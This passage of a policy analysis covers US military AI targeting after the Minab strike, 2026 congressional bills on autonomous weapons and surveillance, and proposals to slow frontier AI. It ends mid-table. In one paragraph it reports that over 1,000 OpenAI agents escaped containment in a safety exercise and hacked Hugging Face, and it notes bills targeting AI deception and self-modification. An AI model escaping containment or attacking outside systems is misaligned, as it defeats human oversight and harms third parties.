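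These cases show that stale records and overwhelmed crews can lead to civilian deaths without AI. But AI can add to the danger, because a system that finds and ranks targets quickly also brings more of the bad records into use. Lewis similarly warned that using AI simply to copy current tasks can speed up the errors people already make. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whoever made the decision.

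This reading also affects who takes the blame. Gizmodo's *Using Grok to Bomb Iran and the Twisted Dream of Causing Death* warned of a world where no human is ever at fault for a machine's killings. Commanders might indeed prefer to blame software, and software companies to blame commanders. If CNN's sources are right, particular officials decided to ignore the alerts, and an inquiry could identify those officials.

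### Targets and victory

Another argument is about whether the strikes achieved anything. In July Cooper reportedly told the White House that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted". By late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few tankers were passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". John Arquilla argued in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026) that strategic air power had failed yet again, even with AI. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, concluded in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* that AI had not helped with strategy.

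The war does not fit well with Andreessen's claim that military strength comes from technological strength, since the United States had a huge technological lead and did not get the outcome it wanted. Palantir could fairly reply that its software finds targets and that choosing the war's aims was Trump's job. According to David, The Atlantic counted at least ten different reasons Trump had given for the war. But if the software's makers are not responsible for the strategy, the 13,000 targets are not evidence that AI wins wars.

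### What an inquiry would have to publish

| Claim | Records that would test it |
|---|---|
| AI made strikes more accurate | Rates of mistaken strikes and civilian deaths, with and without Maven, for similar targets |
| Speed left too little time for checks | How long reviewers spent on each target, how many reviewers there were, and how many targets they rejected |
| Commanders and old data caused the Minab strike | The date of the school's file, the last image anyone checked, and the names or ranks of those who dismissed alerts |
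| Maven or Claude caused the Minab strike | Logs of what each program recommended, what data it used, and which alerts officers could see |

If these records showed that reviewers rejected almost nothing, the nominations may have been excellent or the reviewers may have approved whatever they saw. The Pentagon could find out which by adding known mistakes, such as a clinic labelled as a barracks, to a training exercise and counting how many the reviewers caught.

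Publishing Maven's full logs could help an enemy hide from it, so secrecy is a reasonable objection to releasing them, but it is a weaker reason to withhold everything. After an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 and killed 42 people, Central Command released a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages within seven months. Iran would learn very little about how Maven works from the date of the last photograph of the Minab school that anyone checked.

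## Congress and the 2027 defence bill's rules for autonomous weapons

Congress could order the Pentagon to keep and hand over the kind of records that would settle the dispute over Minab. It could also set limits on the military, as Anthropic tried and failed to do by contract, and these would apply whichever company supplied the software. Democratic senators introduced five bills of this kind between March and June 2026, and in June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a version of the rules into its draft of the annual defence bill.

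Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst, told a committee hearing that there was "really no law" on the military's use of AI and blamed both parties in Congress, according to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*. She had introduced her AI Guardrails Act in March, MeriTalk reported. Among other things, the bill would forbid the Pentagon to let AI decide on a nuclear strike. The Pentagon replied that it already complied with the guardrails she wanted. If it does, the main effect of a law would be to stop the Pentagon from abandoning them later.

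### The bills of June 2026

Four more bills followed within a week. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on 2 June. On 4 June Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which he had worked on with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. On 8 June Adam Schiff of California introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, and Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Coons is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds the Pentagon.

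| Text | Human control | Surveillance inside the US | Nuclear weapons | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand | No autonomous weapons, apart from supervised defences and a few other exceptions | No AI tracking, scoring or profiling of Americans, apart from cases such as a specific threat to a base | No AI to choose targets or to launch | Realistic tests before a senior official approves any high-risk use |
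| Kelly | Commanders can understand, supervise and stop a weapon, "when appropriate given system design" | No provision | No provision | The Pentagon's test director certifies unsupervised weapons and retests after major software updates |
| Coons and Reed | "Appropriate" human judgment, consistent monitoring and a way to switch the weapon off | No monitoring without a warrant, except where existing law allows it | No AI decision to launch | Tests throughout a system's life; each approval lasts three years |
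| Schiff | One commander answers for each attack or class of attacks | No AI tracking of people's location without legal authority; no buying Americans' data from brokers | A human stays in the chain of decision | Tests with realistic civilian activity; new review when algorithms change materially |
| Senate committee | "Appropriate" human judgment and "ultimate human responsibility" | A ban on monitoring individuals, less specific than in rival bills | No AI decision to launch or detonate | The test director checks systems in realistic conditions |

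In July, Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, followed with a draft House bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, which would subject autonomous weapons and other AI-enabled systems to "appropriate levels of human command responsibility". The draft lists no Republican sponsor.

### How much control is enough

Gillibrand is the only one of the four who would ban autonomous weapons as a class. Under her bill the Pentagon could not even develop one, except for uses such as shooting down missiles aimed at a base or a ship. The supervised defences she allows could fire only at military objects, which she defines to exclude people. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets an operator has chosen, would stay legal if they had no autonomous mode.

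The ban is clear, which is its main advantage over the other bills. But if an enemy fielded a drone that could hunt tanks by itself, American forces would have no tested equivalent. Developing and testing one would take years, even if Congress lifted the ban in an emergency. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that no other lawmaker had joined Gillibrand's bill, and that she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defence bill.

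Schiff's proposal would permit autonomous weapons but restrict what they do when their communications fail. An uncrewed weapon that lost contact could attack only targets "previously selected by an authorized human operator". This matters because armies want autonomy largely to counter jamming, which makes a drone that needs a radio link useless, as both sides in Ukraine have learned. Under Schiff's rule, a drone that lost contact could finish attacking a tank its operator had picked but could not look for another. The wording may be looser than he intended, though, because it also mentions "general classes" of targets. An operator who had selected every tank of a certain model before launch might satisfy it.

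Kelly's key term, "ultimate human responsibility", means a commander's ability to understand a weapon's situation, supervise or stop its use of force, and make sure it complies with the law. But he requires supervision, a means of stopping the weapon, and manual control only "when appropriate given system design". A company that built a drone with no radio link could therefore argue that supervision was not appropriate to that design. The qualification makes sense for some weapons, since nobody can supervise a missile in the few seconds before it hits. Kelly could have listed those weapons as exceptions without letting the designer decide how much control the law requires.

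Coons and Reed keep the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and try to make it more specific by sorting weapons into two levels. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to life if it fails, and a Level 2 weapon poses moderate or high risk. The *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) from Senator Chris Coons' office describes this as a way of scaling oversight to risk. However, the bill requires the same review for both levels and does not specify how much human judgment either one needs.

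Coons and Reed's bill would also weaken the safeguard in Directive 3000.09 that requires two rounds of approval by three senior officials. It would give both decisions to the under secretary for research and engineering, currently Emil Michael, who would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding a weapon.

The most unusual part of the Coons–Reed bill would let the secretary exempt a weapon that nobody monitors continuously, after finding it safer and more reliable than approved alternatives that people do monitor. A memo quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) describes human oversight as a requirement only "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". The secretary would notify the four congressional committees responsible for defence policy and spending of the exemption, and any of them could object within 30 days.

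This is a reasonable way to handle Michael's examples of missiles that arrive too fast for people to respond. It also rightly tests whether the machine makes fewer mistakes than the supervised version. But the committees' power to object is legally doubtful, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress cannot overrule an executive decision without passing a law. A secretary might therefore be free to ignore their objections, though officials often respect them because the same committees write their budgets.

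### Software that recommends targets

A rule limited to weapons might not have affected the Minab strike, since Maven recommends targets but does not fire at them. Gillibrand's bill covers this kind of software most clearly. It lists "intelligence fusion or target recommendation for lethal operations" among the "high-consequence" uses that an under secretary, the vice chairman or someone more senior would have to approve. The Pentagon would have to tell Congress 15 days before first using such a system, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. It would also have to name the people accountable.

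The other bills are less certain to cover Maven. Coons and Reed would require reviews of "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, but they exempt autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Pentagon lawyers could easily argue that this exemption includes Maven. Schiff's bill covers weapons that use AI to recommend targets, but exempts systems that only identify them. Its most relevant provision would hold one commander accountable for an attack however much AI contributed to it, so an officer could not excuse a strike on a school by citing the software's recommendation.

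Kelly would create a central record of failures and near misses, modelled on aviation's safety reporting systems. Staff would have to report any case in which AI selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody fired. These reports could reveal a pattern of outdated files before one led to a deadly strike. But the secretary would give Congress only classified briefings on the results, twice a year. The bill does not require a public version for families in Minab or for researchers trying to measure whether AI makes strikes more accurate.

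Approvals can also go out of date. Under the Coons–Reed bill, an approval lasts three years and extends to any "substantially similar variant". If a supplier released four new versions of a model a year, one approval could cover a dozen of them, provided officials judged them similar enough. Hegseth wants soldiers to have new models within 30 days of release, so officials would have a reason to be lenient. Kelly and Schiff handle this better by requiring new tests or a new review after important changes.

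### Surveillance and purchased data

The February talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon failed over bulk commercial data. Coons and Reed would bar the Pentagon from using AI to monitor or profile people in the United States without a warrant, "regardless of the origin of the data used", but they exempt "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". This exemption is close to the Pentagon's own standard of "any lawful use". Because the government can often buy bulk commercial data lawfully, the exemption may allow much of the monitoring and profiling that the ban appears to cover.

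Gillibrand instead lists the kinds of analysis she wants to stop, including linking a person's records across databases, mapping their habits and contacts, and giving them a threat score. Her proposal would also bar the Pentagon from analysing purchased or leaked data mainly to get around other privacy protections. These limits directly address Amodei's worry about what AI can infer from lawfully gathered records.

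Schiff's proposal has the most detailed protections. The Pentagon could not buy Americans' personal data from brokers, or use AI to infer someone's religion or politics. Any agency that received its data would have to follow the same rules. But a drafting problem could undo much of this. A later section exempts unarmed platforms, and autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", from these prohibitions as well as from the weapons rules. An unarmed drone filming a protest fits the first exemption, and a program that sorts people by their politics may well fit the second. Schiff almost certainly did not intend to exempt the main tools of surveillance.

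### What the committee approved

The Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June and approved it by 18 votes to 9. The Arms Control Association reported that the committee's Republican majority accepted language based mostly on the Coons–Reed bill and substantial parts of Kelly's. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) described the rules as a first for the committee.

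The draft tells the Pentagon to build and use these systems so that commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". In practice, this means several things:

- Operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or end an attack.
- Fail-safes must let people take manual control.
- The system must give its controllers enough data to monitor it.
- It must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
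- The Pentagon must log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in an incident repository.

The records and the repository, used together, would be the most valuable of these because they could supply many of the facts missing from the public account of Minab. But the repository would help only if officers reported honestly and someone outside their chain of command could read the reports.

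The draft also bars AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, a ban that members of both parties had proposed in 2023. The committee did not adopt Gillibrand's wider ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. A president could therefore make the final decision from a list of options that AI had drawn up. Critics object to roughly the same arrangement in conventional targeting.

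The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. Coons and Reed wrote this policy into their own bill, and their summary calls it an "urgent strategic imperative". Democrats who objected to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic thus agreed with Hegseth that the armed forces need far more AI. An official who wants to delay a weapon for further tests would have to justify the delay against a policy set by Congress, although the policy also calls for rigorous human oversight.

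The Pentagon's operational testing office, whose staff Hegseth halved in 2025, would do much of the checking. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Congress can refuse that cut, but if it accepts, the new rules would require a much smaller office to test many more systems, some of which change every few months.

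Under Kelly's provision, Trump could still have Directive 3000.09 rewritten, as long as the new version met the law's minimum, which never required a person to approve each attack. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer therefore went too far when they wrote that the provision would effectively override Trump's June order to update the directive because it would stop the Pentagon from removing people from the kill chain. Kelly himself voted against the whole bill, saying, "We cannot write them another blank check." He objected to its cost and to Trump's defiance of Congress over the war with Iran.

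### Who asked for what

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had welcomed parts of Trump's June memorandum, wrote to the leaders of both armed services committees before the votes. Its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asked that members of the armed forces hold "final decision-making authority" over lethal autonomous weapons. This is stricter than the committee's language if it requires a person to decide on each strike, but much the same if a general decision to launch the weapon is enough.

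Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association praised Gillibrand's bill as "ambitious" because it covers a whole category of dangerous uses, according to Responsible Statecraft. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, called for "robust guardrails" in the defence bill to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. Unlike the Google employees who wanted their company to stop serving the military, these groups want the military to use AI under rules.

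Some officers share part of their concern. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads Special Operations Command, said troops "have to be very careful" with AI and must be confident that it delivers violence only where they intend, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. His remarks support testing and training, but they don't show that he wants Congress to require them.

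Coons and Reed linked their bill to the Anthropic dispute. In *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), Coons's office said the bill followed Pentagon attempts to "blacklist and discriminate against" AI companies that insisted on safeguards. But the bill does not limit the Pentagon's power to label a supplier a supply-chain risk, so Hegseth could still have punished Anthropic for refusing his terms if it had been law in February.

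Other parts of the Senate draft probably mattered more to established defence contractors. The draft would bar them from buying back shares and paying dividends, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). It would also create a combatant command for autonomous systems, which would give drone makers a powerful customer inside the Pentagon.

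Legislators kept adding AI proposals after June. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to use the bill to exempt AI work from competition law. In October, senators from both parties proposed new reporting rules and voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Gillibrand had already proposed stricter reporting rules, which would give suppliers of the most capable models 72 hours to report stolen model weights or poisoned training data, and seven days to report a model that deceived people or acted without permission. These are central worries of the AI safety community, and proposals to address them drew support from both parties more easily when they called for reports rather than bans.

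### Republicans and the populist right

No Republican sponsored any of the four June bills when they were introduced, but the Senate Armed Services Committee's vote shows that the party did not reject their main idea. Republicans control the committee and could have left the rules out of the draft. One likely reason they accepted the rules is that they add little to what the Pentagon's own policy already requires. In its summary of the bill, the committee promises to "rebuild the American arsenal" and to make troops "more lethal". A rule on human judgment fits that message as long as it doesn't keep weapons from reaching the front line.

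Vice President Vance has gone further than most of his party in publicly calling for humans to keep control of life-and-death decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation opened its letter with those calls, presumably because a Republican committee chairman would find him harder to dismiss than a Democratic senator. Vance is also the administration's closest link to the populist right, and he has warned against regulating AI too heavily. His remarks make it politically easier for Republicans to support a rule requiring human control, but they don't commit him to any particular text.

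The populists' distrust of technology companies can lead to opposite conclusions about the military. A senator who thinks Silicon Valley has too much power may agree with Hegseth that no chief executive should limit what soldiers do, but may also dislike giving Palantir the data of millions of Americans. Populists helped defeat a ban on state AI laws in 2025, in a Senate vote of 99 to 1. They can therefore beat the industry, but they have not put comparable effort into rules for weapons.

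The parties have more room to agree on surveillance. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying personal data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. More Republicans than Democrats voted for the bill, which the Senate never took up. The House majority, which included civil libertarians from both parties, would have been a natural base of support for Schiff's or Gillibrand's restrictions. The committee chose the weaker Coons–Reed approach instead.

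### What the public thinks

Polls have mostly found Americans opposed to weapons that choose their own targets. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter had the polling company YouGov ask 1,000 Americans how they felt about the trend towards using completely autonomous weapons in war. About 55% were opposed and 26% in favour. In a late 2018 poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Ipsos described such weapons to about 18,800 people in 26 countries and asked how they felt about using them in war. About 61% of the whole sample and 52% of the Americans were opposed.

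Public support for autonomous weapons depends heavily on how the question is asked. Michael Horowitz, who later ran the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, found in experiments published in 2016 that people became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when told that they would protect American troops or that other countries were developing them. Each side in Congress can therefore claim public support by describing a realistic case.

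The polls are also a poor guide to the disputes of 2026 because they covered machines that attack by themselves, while the American military's best-known use of AI in Iran was software that suggested targets to officers. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons may still accept software that finds missile launchers, or may object to it more strongly after Minab.

### From the House bill to the December text

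The House Armed Services Committee approved its own bill four days before Coons and Reed introduced theirs. The approval came on 4 June after heated debates over the Iran war, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). In their *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary*, the committee's Democrats praised the bill as bipartisan work that would help the services field new equipment faster and preserve oversight by Congress. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, saw both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

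The full House had passed its bill by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's draft. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, named after the chairman of the House committee and dated 8 December, appears to be the compromise between the chambers.

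The section headings in its first two parts, on procurement and research, cover ships, aircraft, research programmes and much else. A few concern autonomy or AI, including standards for autonomous defences against small drones, "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed ships, test corridors for small drones and a trial of data security for AI systems. One section deals with deputy directors for the operational testing office and access to its annual reports. Another sets up a "test and evaluation repository", which seems to come from a House proposal for a central list of test sites and other testing resources, as described by the House Armed Services Committee. Unlike the Senate's incident repository, it would not record what went wrong in combat.

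None of these headings refers to human judgment, surveillance or nuclear launch, but the first two parts alone don't show whether the negotiators kept the Senate's rules. Coons and Reed wrote theirs as an addition to the law on buying weapons, and defence bills usually put acquisition policy in a later part. No part of the text binds the Pentagon until both chambers pass it and it becomes law.

### Congress, companies and the limits

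Palmer Luckey and Dario Amodei disagree about almost everything in the Anthropic dispute, but both want elected officials to make the final decision. The principle is sound, because a law applies to every supplier and voters can remove the people who wrote it. It is less useful for deciding what should happen before Congress acts.

In the year before these bills, Congress had mostly legislated on procedure. The 2026 defence law created an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials to plan for advanced AI, and required a standard way of assessing the models the Pentagon uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Both measures are useful, but neither prohibits any use of AI. By September the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic and replaced it for most classified work. Congress moved quickly by its own standards, producing a committee draft three months after Slotkin's bill,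 but it was still negotiating in December.

Speed would matter less if the resulting limits were strong. But the Senate draft would let the Pentagon build fully autonomous weapons, which Anthropic refused to support, and its surveillance rule is weaker than the clause on commercial data that Anthropic wanted. A legislator could fairly reply that Anthropic's preferences are not the standard for good policy, and that Congress may weigh the same risks and decide to allow more. Congress clearly makes that decision when members debate an autonomous weapon and approve it, but less clearly when they adopt a phrase such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" and leave the Pentagon to define it.

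A statute built on that phrase would still do some good. A president could not cancel it with a memorandum, as Trump did with Biden's, and the required records would give a later Congress something to investigate. Congress would have to do most of the enforcing, because judges rarely agree to review how the military chooses targets. Coons and Reed would require annual reports until 2037 but would not withhold money from a weapon that breaks the rules. Gillibrand's limits, which she introduced alone, would have settled more of the argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon than those in any other Senate bill from June.

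## The campaign to slow frontier AI and the money spent against it

The defence bill is about how the military uses AI. A separate campaign to slow companies' development of the most powerful models grew quickly in the second half of 2026. Several of its best-known supporters sell those models to the Pentagon or want to, so people can want slower AI development without wanting less military AI.

An accident in July made the campaign more urgent. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI then paused parts of its work on new models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios'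 *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of names later rose to 1,324, and the programmer Simon Willison listed Pachocki, Dario Amodei and OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever among them.

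The signatories worried about automated AI development, in which AI does much of the research that produces the next AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes their statement that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to pace automated AI development. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out.

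The signatories' request does not mention weapons, the armed forces or military contracts, which probably made it easier for people who disagree about the Pentagon to sign. But governments could not exempt the military if they ever carried out the request. If inspectors counted chips only in commercial data centres, the United States or China could move a forbidden training run to an army base.

Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the political setting might explain it. The Trump administration opposes a formal system of approvals, but it was already holding up some models case by case. Export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of a third.

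### Amodei's plan

In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for slower development and a three-part plan for regulation. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

In November, Amodei's *Part 2* outlined legislation for the leading labs. The labs would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a dangerous training run. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

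These rules apply to developers, and none concerns autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the two uses Amodei refused to support in February. They would affect the Pentagon mainly by changing when it gets new models. The waiting period would delay the new model's successor but not the new model itself, which Hegseth could still give to soldiers within 30 days, as he wants.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

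Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went much further on 23 September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It has three main parts:

- A permanent ban on superintelligence, which the sponsors define as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity".
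- A pause on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules.
- A ban on systems with certain warning signs, or "precursor" traits. These include the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

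Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the sponsors cite the Hugging Face attack and point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards. Some AI company employees endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a Google DeepMind engineer, who told Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

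The sponsors' case is about losing control of AI, not about how armies use it. The summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the ban to any "person or entity" and does not mention the Pentagon. The Supreme Court presumes that the word "person" in a federal law does not include the government. "Entity" is broader, but a judge might not read it to include the armed forces. Unless the bill's definitions expressly cover federal agencies, the Pentagon could argue that it is exempt from a ban that applies to companies such as Anthropic.

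The sponsors compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but American law stops private citizens from building atomic bombs while letting the government keep thousands. A law meant to prevent superintelligence altogether might therefore still allow a government-run project of the kind Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted. The sponsors could remove the doubt by adding a few words that extend the ban to federal agencies.

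Even without those words, the bill would greatly affect the military because it would restrict the military's suppliers. Switching from one American company to another would not get around it, so the replacement argument would have little force inside the United States. The pause would probably not affect the software that spots trucks in drone footage, since training it takes a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations, but it would stop work on new versions of the large language models that staff officers use. The ban on precursor traits could reach further. Those traits include hacking ability, so Anthropic might be unable to supply the NSA with a model like Mythos.

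| Proposal | What it would slow | Effect on the Pentagon | Answer on China |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Nothing yet; it is a request for tools to pace automated AI development | None directly | An international effort |
| Amodei's plan, November | The step from one very strong model to the next | Later arrival of some models | A lead protected by chip controls, his position since 2024 |
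| Sanders and Casar bill, September | All advanced AI for a time, and superintelligence permanently | Binds its suppliers; unclear whether it binds the department | Treaties, coordination with allies and export controls |

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes the libertarian case against the bill. The bill would ban any system with "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Its sponsors say that current models can automate such research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw products already in use. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations. The first objection is strong because a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence is a very loose standard for a law that can send people to prison.

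Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and thinks it might win some Republican votes. Common Dreams reported that Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, had introduced a milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal standards agency would publish voluntary guidelines for AI agents.

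### Whether China would gain

President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. If he is right about superintelligence, an American pause that China ignored would be a disaster for the United States.

Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry sets its own limits according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against leaving safety to the companies, but it does not cover what happens if Chinese labs keep going. The bill addresses that risk with treaties and export controls. Treaties take years, though, and the pause would start at once. Export controls could slow China in the meantime if they held, but they had loosened by May.

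Supporters of the ban could give a better answer by using Max Tegmark's argument that a country gains nothing by being first to build AI it cannot control. That argument depends on how likely loss of control is. It also applies only to superintelligence, so it would not reassure an admiral who worries that China will have better ordinary AI during a two-year American pause.

Amodei's smaller delay is easier to defend. If American labs were 12 months ahead and took three big steps a year, and Chinese labs never waited, waiting 90 days at each step would shrink the lead to about three months after a year. Waiting 60 days would shrink it to about six. These figures overstate the loss, because researchers would get other work done while they waited. But a country could sustain such a policy for only a year or two unless something also slowed its rival.

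Some legislators and campaigners want to start with an agreement with China. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for one on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for confronting the problem but did not endorse their ban. He had earlier urged Trump and Xi to make a deal both sides could verify and enforce.

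### Sacks and the investors

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar and still advises him, has been the campaign's most prominent opponent. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He has also asked why companies need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*).

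OpenAI's partial pause shows that a company can slow down by itself, but one that does so for long loses customers and researchers to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives this as the reason no lab will act alone. The labs can't easily agree to slow down together either, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Sacks's question is fair to a chief executive who could take an easy precaution today and doesn't, but less fair as an argument that the government has no role.

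Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which a company gets the government to write rules that protect it from competitors. Some on the left share this suspicion. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump was foolish to say no regulation was needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation.

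Anthropic could benefit. A $20 million risk assessment is a nuisance to a company with billions in revenue but could ruin a start-up. However, Amodei's proposed rules target the leading labs, and the waiting period would apply to whichever company has the strongest model, often Anthropic. Whether the plan protects incumbents depends on details such as who must comply and who picks the evaluators. The charge is a good reason to read those clauses closely, but it doesn't show that the risks are invented.

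*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability, under which people harmed by a product sue its maker, to a system of approvals. Liability would do little for military AI, whatever its merits for chatbots, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that people generally cannot sue a military contractor over a design flaw if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. The families in Minab would have even less chance in an American court.

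Techno-optimist investors object to slowing down. Andreessen claims that any delay would lead to deaths, and his partners fear China if America pauses alone. The journalists who host the podcast *Machine Gods*, who are critics, wrote that the view that government should spread AI as fast as possible is "represented loudest by the Andreessen Horowitz wing of the Republican Party", as quoted in *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026). That wing is only part of the party, and Steve Bannon, from the populist right, has joined Sanders in opposing data centres.

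### Selling to the military while asking to slow down

OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI supply the Pentagon, and Anthropic is in court partly to win the right to do so. Yet Amodei, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the September call to slow development.

These positions are consistent. Pacing limits how quickly a lab moves from one model to the next, while a military contract concerns who uses existing models. Someone can believe that the army should have good software for shooting down drones and also that no company should let AI design its successor unsupervised. Amodei connects the two by reasoning that democracies should be strong enough to risk some caution.

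Former military leaders can hold the same combination of views. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which gained more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety. Bannon signed it, as did Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The reverse combination is also common. A Google employee may object to classified work but be happy for Gemini to improve as fast as possible.

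In practice the two aims can still conflict. Money is a small part of the problem, since Pentagon contracts bring in little compared with commercial sales. Politics is a bigger part, because commanders who depend on a company's models have a reason to want the next one quickly, and Hegseth's January memo made speed the department's policy. Chinese officers will also find it harder to believe in an American slowdown if the same labs are refining models for "warfighting". An executive who wants both could reduce the conflict by supporting inspections that include military data centres, which would also test the executive's commitment much better than another essay.

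### The election money

The largest group opposing AI regulation is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and reported raising $125 million by the end of the year. Its best-known backers are Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. It wants one light national standard for AI in place of separate state laws.

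Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First to support candidates who favour safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's political arm, Public First Action, in February 2026, two weeks before Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms. Meta planned to spend $65 million through its own groups, mainly on state races.

| Group | Money | Ties to defence |
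|---|---|---|
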